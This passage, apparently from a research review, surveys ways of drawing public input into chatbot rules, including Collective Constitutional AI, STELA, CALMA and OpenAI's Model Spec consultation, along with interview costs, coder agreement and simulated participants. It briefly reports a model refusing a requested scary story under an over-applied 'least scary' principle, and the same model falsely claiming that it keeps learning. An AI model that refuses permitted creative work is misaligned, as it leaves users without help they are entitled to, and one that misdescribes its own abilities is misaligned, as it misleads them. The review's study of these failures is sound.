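Members of the public could help write rules for a chatbot to follow, since it can't look up the retired woman's exact words whenever somebody asks for help with a family quarrel. They discuss or write down how a chatbot should behave, researchers condense their statements into rules, and a language model applies the rules when it labels pairs of replies for training. Klingefjord and colleagues had a similar aim for their moral graph but questioned people one at a time. In principle, writing rules with the public combines the strengths of interviews and ratings, because people can give reasons and a model can use the rules to produce as many labels as training needs. How well this works in practice depends a lot on how much of what people said is left by the time a model uses the rules.

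### Who decides what to discuss

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) describe focus groups they ran at Google DeepMind with people from four historically marginalised communities in the United States. They recruited 12 women, 12 Southeast Asian Americans, 11 African Americans and 9 Latino Americans, and held two 90-minute discussions per community, with different people in each. They place their work in the same participatory tradition as VSD.

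Participants discussed example conversations between a chatbot and a user. Experts on hateful speech first listed typical insults and stereotypes about each community. The researchers then had a language model play both user and chatbot to generate hundreds of conversations per theme, and picked 6 to 10 for each session. They left out the harmless and the very offensive ones, because borderline cases give people more to discuss. Before meeting, participants rated how appropriate each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 7 and explained their ratings. After the sessions, the researchers coded the discussions, turned the results into a single ruleset, and asked experts from the communities to review it. The researchers also compared it with three rulesets written by AI developers.

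Participants could therefore tie their reasons to a particular reply and answer one another's objections, which raters can't do. But the researchers had already chosen hateful and harmful speech as the subject, because the industry treats it as a priority. A participant who cared more about bad advice on immigration law would have had to change the subject. The groups were also about as small as the sample of heart patients, so they could easily have missed less common views.

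Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *CALMA*, object to STELA's preset themes and let participants decide which qualities of an answer matter. In their pilot, 11 American students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 15 professionals from India talked to a chatbot that taught history to school pupils. They could ask it about anything. They then labelled its answers with whatever qualities they noticed and grouped similar labels together. Finally, six of the students and 12 of the professionals met in separate groups to agree on a list of qualities and define each one.

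All the MIT students labelled the same answer about Thanksgiving. Their labels included "factual", "dry", "incomplete", "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". If they had compared it with another answer instead of labelling it, the data would have included none of these descriptions. The table lists some of the qualities the two groups settled on.

| Subject | MIT students | Indian professionals |
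|---|---|---|
| Perspectives | How events affected different groups, and which views are minority views | Key perspectives, such as those of coloniser and colonised |
| Evidence | Varied sources, or a statement of where the answer comes from | Accurate claims with sources that reflect different centres of power |
| Feeling | Empathy with the user and solidarity with the user's community | Compassion for the user and for the people or subject discussed |
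| Mistakes | Admitting gaps in its information | Avoiding misleading simplifications and challenging false premises |
| Found on one list only | How local or global the answer should be | Not telling the user how to think |

Both groups used the label "bias", but the students mostly meant racial and cultural bias, while the professionals meant religious and colonial bias. Merging the labels by their wording would have hidden that difference. The pilot can't show how Americans and Indians differ in general, because neither sample was representative. The Indian group also met online, was twice as large and lost time to technical problems, which left less time for definitions.

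The participants defined the qualities but did not have to agree on how much of each they wanted. For example, one wanted answers about the invention of printing to go beyond the West, but couldn't say how the chatbot should recognise which questions need this. Another found it hard to leave politics out, because people notice a quality precisely when they take a side on it. Some of the Indian participants thought they hadn't reached a consensus, and blamed either a lack of time or their own inflexibility. Soni and colleagues did not train a model on the lists, so it isn't clear how much difference they would make.

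### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They worked at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to shape technology. Their 1,002 participants were representative of American adults in age, gender, income and region. In pilots, people who knew nothing about generative AI had often submitted junk, so the team only invited people who had recently read about it and discussed it. This probably improved the data, but it excluded people who know little about chatbots and may still be affected by them.

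Participants used a version of the voting website Pol.is. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, and each person voted on at least 30 statements and could then add their own. Participants didn't talk to one another and didn't have to explain their votes or statements, so the process recorded their words but few of their reasons. Huang and colleagues accept that real deliberation, and examples of a chatbot's behaviour, might have produced more considered views.

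Moderators cut the participants' 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals that a constitution couldn't implement. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a rule for choosing between two replies can't make a chatbot report a crime. The participant who wrote it may have wanted something from the company rather than from the model. VSD researchers can act on such requests, and have used people's objections to set company policy on credit and reviews.

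The team then had to decide which statements had enough support to include. Pol.is divided participants into two opinion groups based on their votes, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score was the share of the first group who agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second, and the lowest score among the included statements was 0.723. If 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group agree with a statement, about 88% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69, so it is excluded. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included.

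*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless calls the process a kind of majority rule. That is partly unfair, because the score lets either opinion group block a statement that the other wants. But the score only protects groups that the software finds in the votes, and it gives a minority no way to add a statement that others oppose. A principle about making answers accessible to disabled people, for example, passed because most other people agreed with it.

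The scoring also removes disagreements. Two of the failed statements contradict each other, as one puts the common good above individual preferences and the other puts individual liberty above collective welfare. The organisers had written both to get participants started. Neither is in the constitution, which therefore doesn't say how to weigh individual liberty against the common good. Huang and colleagues interpret the low level of conflict over most statements as common ground. This may be too hopeful, because people can agree that an AI should be fair and still disagree about what is fair, as the PRISM participants did about truth.

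Next, the team merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between replies. Several people did the merging independently and then settled their differences. The team tried to change as little as possible, but the statements still lost some of their meaning.

| What the statements asked for | What the principle asks for | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| All sides of a question, with two of the three statements mentioning politics | Balanced information on all sides of a situation | The link to politics |
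| That AI should never control humans or have the ambition to rule them | The reply least likely to control, rule or lead humans | "Never", and the concern about ambition |
| Accessibility for disabled people, in three statements | The reply most accessible to disabled people | The fact that several people raised it |

The result was 75 equally weighted principles. About half of their ideas also appear in the comparison set, the 58 principles Anthropic had published for Claude. The public's version focuses more on objectivity and accessibility, and over half of its principles encourage something good instead of discouraging something bad. Anthropic's version draws on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, and many about power-seeking and self-preservation in AI systems.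 The organisers had offered participants a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives, but the public's constitution contains no such principle. This isn't surprising, given that all the participants were American.

### What the principles did to the model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including raters' choices about which answers were helpful. The public's principles therefore replaced the developer's, but not the raters' choices. In the table of main results, the last two rows use the Elo scale and are based on people who talked to both models and picked the better reply.

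| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Only the difference in harmlessness is statistically significant, and only barely. With a gap of 22 points, people would pick the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. The direction of the difference is also slightly uncertain, because Huang and colleagues discuss this score as harmlessness but label it "harmfulness" in their table.

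The clearest benefit was on a test of social bias, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, with an especially large improvement for disability. The researchers suggest that the principle on accessibility may explain the disability result. The principles on objectivity may also have taught the model to answer that it can't tell, which is correct for such questions. On political questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

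The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model answered no and explained the evidence, while the other model replied that it had no view. The public's wish for objectivity seems to have produced a better answer here.

Two other replies show how a short rule can go wrong when it is separated from the case that prompted it. One principle is to choose the "least scary" reply. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, and the other model wrote one. The person who proposed the rule may have been thinking of threats, and an interviewer could have found out by asking about horror stories. Another principle favours replies that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model claimed that it was always learning and became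 smarter with more data. The other model explained, more accurately, that it doesn't learn from its conversations. The public's constitution also includes a principle that the model should be as truthful as possible, but it doesn't specify which principle takes priority.

The camera quarrel would raise the same difficulty, because the principle of respecting human autonomy supports the refusal, while the principle of encouraging the common good and peaceful dialogue supports the trial. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle. The examples therefore suggest that the principles made a difference, but don't show how often.

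### Separating aims from predictions

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) criticise principles such as choosing the reply with "the most good qualities", because whoever applies them has to decide what is good. They also see a problem with asking the public to judge replies. A person's choice mixes what they want with what they think will happen, and they could be wrong about what will happen. For example, someone who picks the camera trial may want the mother to give in, or may want her to stay in control and expect a trial to end the quarrel sooner.

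Konya and colleagues asked the public about aims and left the rules to experts. They tried this on three kinds of conversation about mental health, from general information to emergencies. About 300 Americans first discussed their experiences online and wrote more than 1,000 statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. Around ten people voted on each statement, and software predicted how the others would have voted. GPT-4 condensed the statements that had support across demographic groups into a list of objectives, and seven mental health experts improved the wording. About 300 people then voted on the objectives. Each objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in the demographic group that supported it least.

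Between 96% and 98% of people supported the final sets of objectives. In an earlier project, a public policy on how AI should handle mental health had 76% support. Konya and colleagues suggest that people agree more easily on objectives than on policies. That is probably right, but it also means some of the disagreement has moved to a stage where the public has no vote.

Starting from example replies, the experts wrote 9 to 27 rules for each kind of conversation and judged whether each rule would help or hinder each objective. A rule's weight is the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hinder, averaged over the objectives. GPT-4o then graded how well a reply followed each rule, from −1 to 1. A reply that fully follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and fully breaks one with a weight of 0.3 would score (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.6 + 0.3), or 0.33.

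These scores closely matched experts' judgments of 65 replies, with a correlation of 0.84. They would rank a reply that the experts considered in line with the objectives above one that they didn't about 96% of the time. This is a good result for a small test, but it shows only that the rules reproduce expert judgment, because the public never saw the rules or judged the replies, and the researchers didn't train a model.

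The rules can also include concrete examples, which are rare in the 75 principles. One rule is to avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions, with "You should just break up with your partner" as an example of what not to say. But a concrete rule can still serve a popular objective badly. One such objective is that the user feels validated and reassured, and a matching rule is to highlight the user's strengths. In the case of the mother who had been too sharp with her daughter, that rule would favour the reply that praised her patience.

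Konya and colleagues also note that their participants were unusually optimistic about AI. Only 19% were more concerned than excited, compared with 52% in a national survey. The researchers use their method to look for shared aims and leave conflicting ones to future work.

### When the developer has the last word

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to use public input on the Model Spec, a document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave and already governs commercial chatbots. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. They ranked four replies to each prompt, explained their rankings, scored criteria for a good reply, and wrote some of their own. Three of the replies were meant to represent different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

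OpenAI started with an unusually full record of each person's choices, reasons and standards. It then had a reasoning model rank the replies people had ranked, this time according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content and criticism of pseudoscience.

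The 80% agreement is encouraging, but it would be more informative alongside a figure for how often participants agreed with one another. OpenAI also says that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences rather than from the Spec.

The researchers used the disagreements to propose changes in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to people's. In the second, a researcher read the material and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent in one conversation. But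 the second method would be hard to use with millions of participants, because no researcher could read everything.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified its policy on political content, declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of targeting, and put off a change on erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to the rules that rank highest in the Spec. In Coyne's terms, it treated participants as witnesses whose evidence it should consider rather than as representatives with a right to decide.

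A reasonable argument for this is that participants considered one prompt at a time, so they had little reason to think about what would happen if a campaign generated a million tailored messages, while reviewers could consider that risk. But OpenAI could also have described the risk to participants, as VSD researchers do with value scenarios, and asked them again. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, and it accepts that its interpretation may not match what they meant. It also focused on widely shared views and left disagreement among participants for later research.

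OpenAI has published the dataset, so outsiders can look for dissent that the company set aside. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

### Rules built from reasons

A more recent project, *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), tries to keep reasons in the process for longer. It starts from people's own words in two existing datasets: the reasons raters gave for their choices in HelpSteer2, and people's written instructions to an AI in PRISM. A language model rewrites each text as one or more general principles, groups similar ones and summarises each group.

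One of their examples shows why the reasons help. A user writes that they have "a flurk in my glooben", and both replies politely ask what this means. The rater preferred the longer reply because the shorter one sounded snarky in asking the user to rephrase the question in English. A model that saw only the label might instead infer a rule in favour of detail.

Raters' reasons were mostly about whether an answer was direct and helpful, while PRISM's instructions focused much more on tone, fairness and safety. Bell and colleagues explain that raters rarely mention problems that a well-trained model no longer has. For example, people may want a rule against insults but rarely praise a chatbot for not insulting them. A constitution based only on reactions to existing replies could leave out what people care about most.

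To protect less common views in PRISM, the researchers group similar principles and give each large enough cluster, which can be as few as three statements, its own representative. This is more generous to minorities than the voting in Collective Constitutional AI. But when they choose the final principles, they favour those closest to the centre of all the statements, which they treat as a rough sign of consensus, so an unusual view can have a representative after the grouping and still be left out of the final principles.

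People preferred the constitution that drew on reasons and stated values to one inferred from labels alone, both for their own use and for wider use. They also thought it more coherent and morally grounded. Models trained on the two constitutions differed little on standard tests, although the model trained on the preferred one put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. People evidently preferred the written principles, but that doesn't show that they would prefer the chatbot trained on them.

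Another problem is that a company must agree to use the rules the public writes. The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped organise Collective Constitutional AI, responded in *Community Models* with a repeatable process that lets any group write a constitution for an open model. A group of older people could then settle on rules for family quarrels without waiting for a national sample to agree. They would still have to condense their discussion into principles, and members who lost the argument would still have to accept the result or use another model.

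*A million authors of alignment* proposes to avoid most of the condensing by training models on stories that communities write about how an AI should behave. A story about the camera could include the frightened children, the new friend and the device that shows only that somebody is visiting. A model might still draw the wrong lesson from the story, and it would be harder for developers to check for that than to check whether a reply follows a rule.

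## What it takes to use interviews at the scale of preference data

A story or a long interview preserves more of what people mean than a one-line principle does, but someone has to work out what it implies. Interviewing as many people as PRISM surveyed would be expensive, and nobody could keep 1,500 transcripts in mind at once. Developers can save money by having a language model sort the transcripts, or even answer in place of the people, but both shortcuts lose some of what makes interviews useful.

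### What an interview costs

PRISM was cheap. Its 1,500 participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, or £10.50 each and about £15,750 in total. This leaves out the recruitment website's fees, the researchers' time and the cost of running 21 models. Participants scored 68,371 replies, so each score cost about 23p in pay, including pay for the survey. For the follow-up study, PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues paid 530 people £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in total.

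Few interview studies publish comparable figures. Nevedal, Reardon and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid versus traditional qualitative analysis using the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research*, recorded how long analysts spent on 57 telephone interviews about new practices at American veterans' hospitals. Two analysts coded every transcript separately, met to settle their differences, and then summarised the results for each hospital. This took 683 hours, and transcription cost $7,250. The 683 hours probably leave out the interviews themselves, which took an hour each, because the times given for the other steps already add up to roughly that total. Including the interviews brings it to about 740 hours, or 13 hours per interview.

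Estimates of recruiting costs and participants' pay have to come from other studies. *Virtual Versus In-Person Focus Groups* projected that one in-person group would cost $984 for recruiting and $720 for incentives. *Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online* first gave participants a $40 gift card, then raised the amount to $80 to attract more people. The table combines these figures with an assumed analyst cost of $40 an hour.

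| Item | Assumption | Cost per interview |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | 1.37 times the participant's pay, as in the focus group budget | $82 |
| Participant's pay | Midway between $40 and $80 | $60 |
| Interviewing | 1 hour | $40 |
| Transcription | $7,250 divided by 57 | $127 |
| Preparing and coding the transcript | 6 hours | $240 |
| Summarising and interpreting | 6 hours | $240 |
| Total | | $789 |

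The hourly rate affects the total per interview most. At $20 an hour the total falls to $529, and at $80 it rises to $1,309. At $40 an hour, 1,500 interviews would cost about $1.2 million, or slightly less if interpretation work grew more slowly than the number of interviews. That is about 60 times the total paid to PRISM's participants (at $1.25 to the pound), although this comparison understates PRISM's cost because it leaves out researchers' time.

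Prices for preference labels vary too. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book since updated, one piece of human preference data costs about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a label from a language model costs less than a cent. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.67 for a person's label and $0.06 for a model's, excluding the cost of training raters. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives a price of ¥6.3, or roughly $0.90, for three people to judge the same pair.

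At $1 a label, one interview costs as much as 789 labels, and the 160,000 comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 dataset cost as much as about 200 interviews. But a developer doesn't need as many interviews as labels. A random sample of 120 people, as many as in the plaza interviews, would rarely miss a view held by 5% of the population. On the assumptions above, those interviews would cost about $95,000. A company that can afford a large preference dataset can afford an interview study of this size, but it would struggle to interview all its users or to repeat the study every week, which is how often Anthropic collected new labels.

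Researchers can also cut the cost of analysis. In a second round of 72 interviews, Nevedal and colleagues had one analyst enter notes straight into a table and another correct them against the recording. This took 409.5 hours and needed no transcripts. Under the same assumptions, each interview would cost about $410. The analysts already knew a detailed set of categories well, though they could add to it. A team that doesn't yet know what matters to people would find this harder and might overlook anything that didn't fit its categories.

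Written interviews avoid the cost of transcription. *Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online* describes 48 interviews and 24 focus groups held face to face, by video or in writing. People wrote fewer words than they spoke, but the themes did not differ significantly. Written focus groups were also more likely to include a dissenting opinion, but the researchers made many comparisons and warn against relying on this one. All participants were women from one part of North Carolina who had recently been pregnant, so the results may not hold for retired people who type slowly.

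An automated interviewer would save more. At PRISM's rate of pay, an extra hour with each of its 1,500 participants would cost £13,500. But coding the transcripts by hand, at six hours each, would take 9,000 hours, or about five years for one person working full time. Cheaper interviews will therefore only add to the backlog of transcripts unless a language model can do most of the coding.

### How well people and models agree on what was said

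To find out whether coding is consistent, researchers usually have two people code the same material and calculate their kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so a rare category doesn't look reliable just because coders seldom use it. Suppose two coders read 100 instructions to an AI, and each marks 50 as asking for truthfulness. If they marked at random, they would agree on about 50 of the 100. If they actually agree on 74, kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.48. Suppose each coder also marks four instructions as asking for privacy, with only two in common. They agree on 96 of the 100 because both left most instructions unmarked, but chance alone would produce agreement on about 92, so kappa is again 0.48.

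Two people coded PRISM's written instructions for Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale. On the tenth of the answers that both coded, their average kappa was 0.49. A language model using the same categories had a kappa of 0.55 with the human coding on those answers and 0.51 on the full set. All three figures indicate moderate agreement. Nine of the model's ten most common values were also among the human coder's top ten, but the model assigned categories more freely, so its counts were higher.

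This doesn't show that the model was a better second coder than a person. The main coder had seen the model's results before she coded the full set, and thinks they made her more alert to requests for an obedient AI. She had studied the answers beforehand, and the second person didn't see the model's results, so the human figure is less affected by the model. The two people also disagreed for consistent reasons, because they understood categories such as customisation differently. Discussing the definitions first would probably have helped.

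Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also tried letting a model work alone. It read the answers one at a time and kept its own list of categories. The categories were sensible at first, but as the model read more answers, they became too broad or began to duplicate one another, and the model rarely corrected them. That is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to process thousands of interviews. At least with the method they used, a model is apparently much better at applying categories that people have written than at inventing good ones.

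The instructions averaged only 40 words. Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, used 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, worries and families. Six experts, including anthropologists and economists, each identified the main values in every interview, using Schwartz's ten broad types of value. Their agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.389. The researchers compared the top three values chosen by a majority of experts with the top three chosen by four open models.

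| Who chose the values | Match with the experts' top three | Match when order counts |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, compared with the others | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3 | 56.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.1 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Small | 50.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a small version | 24.9 | 17.9 |

A perfect match scores 100, and three values picked at random from ten would score about 30 in the first column. Qwen3 did nearly as well as an expert at finding the right values, but clearly worse at ranking them. Ranking matters for a chatbot because most people care about both independence and safety, and the hard part of the camera quarrel is deciding which comes first.

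All four models found the value "security" much more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the models may have noticed something the experts missed, but the models may also share a bias from their training. If they do, the retired woman's wish to keep her visitors private might be put in the same category as her children's wish to keep her safe. Combining several models raised the scores by 6 to 10 points, depending on the measure, but it can't remove a bias they all share.

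The two most consistent models were also overconfident. Their answers varied less between prompts than the experts' answers did between people. The models were also often uncertain about different values from the ones the experts disagreed on, so a developer couldn't use that uncertainty to decide which interviews a person should reread. These are small models, and the study covers only 12 interviews, so stronger models may well do better. But *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) also tested larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. A single expert coded almost all the features in its main dataset, so that part of the test cannot measure how much experts would disagree.

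Even perfect agreement between coders would not prove that the categories capture what people mean. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite the Global AI Dialogues project, whose participants widely agreed that AI used in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took this to mean good answers, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean answers adapted to the student. Two coders could mark "accessibility" every time, reach a kappa of 1, and still miss this difference. As a practical compromise, people could write the categories and code a sample twice, and a model could code the rest. People would then have to keep reading some of what participants said in each category to check that it hadn't merged different views.

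### Simulated participants

A developer could save even more by not asking people at all. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The model received the person's demographic details, the instructions they had written for an AI, and their description of their own values. It then ranked the four chatbots, in one version after reading the person's actual conversations with them and in the other after holding its own.

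Both versions reproduced the chatbots' overall popularity almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98, although the first swapped the top two. With only four chatbots, a high correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be with more. The simulations were much worse at predicting individuals' rankings, which the researchers measured with Kendall's tau. Four chatbots make six pairs, and tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, with the difference divided by six.

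| Ranking compared with the person's own | Tau | Pairs in the same order, out of 6 | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 3.0 | 25% |
| Simulation that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 3.3 | 32.3% |
| Simulation that read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 3.7 | 40.1% |
| The person's scores, turned into a ranking | 0.57 | 4.7 | 68.8% |

A simulation can be right about a group and wrong about many of its members. If 60% of people prefer A and a model randomly assigns that preference to 60% of its simulated people, the total is right, but the model matches each individual only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), barely better than a coin toss. A developer might accept this to find out which chatbot is more popular, but would learn very little about what the daughter objects to.

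The simulated people also behaved differently from real ones. In the version with new conversations, they ranked the first chatbot in the list best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%, while real people showed only a slight preference for the last position. They chose familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while only real people raised subjects such as abortion and immigration to the UK. They differed from one another much less than real people did, especially on emotional wellbeing. They also flattered the chatbots more. When a real user became more flattering, the chatbot tended to do the same, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the chatbot became less so. A developer who tested for sycophancy with simulated users could therefore miss how it builds up with real ones.

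Kirk and colleagues point out that they tested a simple, widely used method with a model that is no longer the best available. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, based their simulations on far more information about each person. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and played games with real money, and they did both again two weeks later. The researchers first simulated the participants with GPT-4o and have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5.

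| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in the money games |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer for everybody | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Interviews clearly helped with attitudes, closing half the gap between giving everyone the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. Demographic details barely improved on the most common answer. Other papers cite a more favorable figure from the earlier version. For example, *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that the interview-based agents reached 85% of people's own consistency, but giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75% by the same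 measure.

But interviews did not improve the simulations in the money games, where people had to choose between keeping money and sharing or risking it. The simulated people acted more like calculating investors than the real ones did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves but not how they balance their values against incentives. The mother who asks for frank advice and then picks praise would be hard to simulate for the same reason. The researchers did not test whether their simulations could predict which chatbot reply a person would prefer.

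The agents' attitudes were also too easy to predict from their political ideology. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among the participants and 0.57 among agents based on demographic details. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced the agents' correlation only to 0.38. A simulated conservative is therefore more consistently conservative than a real one, so the unusual combinations of views that an interviewer might discover are most likely to disappear. Three of the researchers co-founded a company that sells such simulations and a fourth holds equity in it, although they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

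Much shorter interviews might be nearly as useful for prediction. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Interviews may be unnecessary for predicting groups. The European study used none, and on questions left out of the model's training, about 4.5% of answers would have had to change for its predictions to match the real results. Using the national figure as the prediction gave 5.6%, only about one percentage point worse.

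Simulations could still help researchers test a script before using it on people, or choose which replies to show them, but they are a poor substitute for interviews. The agent built from the retired woman's life story might correctly predict that she dislikes cameras, but it couldn't explain why unless she had mentioned her new friend. Researchers also can't use it to find out whether somebody has misunderstood her.

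### Who can change the result

Even if all these problems were solved and a company could interview a million people accurately for very little money, it could still ignore what they said. *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, by Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), warns against "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to contribute and presents the result as more democratic than it is. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Rating answers for pay is work. Most interviews and surveys about AI are consultation, since the company asks for opinions and then decides. Participation as justice requires lasting relationships and a real share of power.

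By this standard, the number of people consulted is a poor measure of their influence. Neither the 81,000 Claude users Anthropic interviewed nor the participants in OpenAI's project could require either company to change anything, and better interviews alone would not give them that power. Value sensitive design has the same weakness, because designers decide how many objections will block a feature and can usually overrule the result.

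Consultation can still be worthwhile. The heart patients had no formal power over the security researchers, but the designers learned from their reasons for disliking tattoos. Companies also have responsibilities they can't hand to a sample of the public, such as protecting people whom most participants dislike. The objection is strongest when a company uses consultation to claim public approval, because participants who can't reject the final rules haven't approved them.

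Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that the scale of general-purpose models keeps communities from meaningfully shaping them, because nobody can discuss every possible use in enough detail. They propose that people concerned with a particular field, such as clinical care, financial services or journalism, develop shared rules and tools for it. Communities could then shape individual applications within that field. Focusing on one field narrows the possible harms enough for people to discuss them, and several applications can use the same rules and tools.

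There is some evidence that narrower training can work. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research by Kumar and colleagues, who trained models on text from particular Reddit communities and found that those communities preferred the results. But a community can prefer a model without controlling it. For a chatbot that advises older people living at home, control might mean a panel of older people, relatives and carers that approves the rules before release, sees how the chatbot applies them, and can stop a change it rejects. The panel could discuss real cases at length, and 120 interviews would be a reasonable number for one service, even though they would be a tiny sample of a global chatbot's users.

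Even then, the panel would depend on the company that makes the underlying model, which could change the model's behaviour or withdraw it. A panel also needs members who can disagree with the organisation paying them. Narrowing the community doesn't guarantee agreement within it. The mother and her daughter would both qualify for a seat, but one of them might strongly oppose the rule the panel adopts about refusing a family's help.
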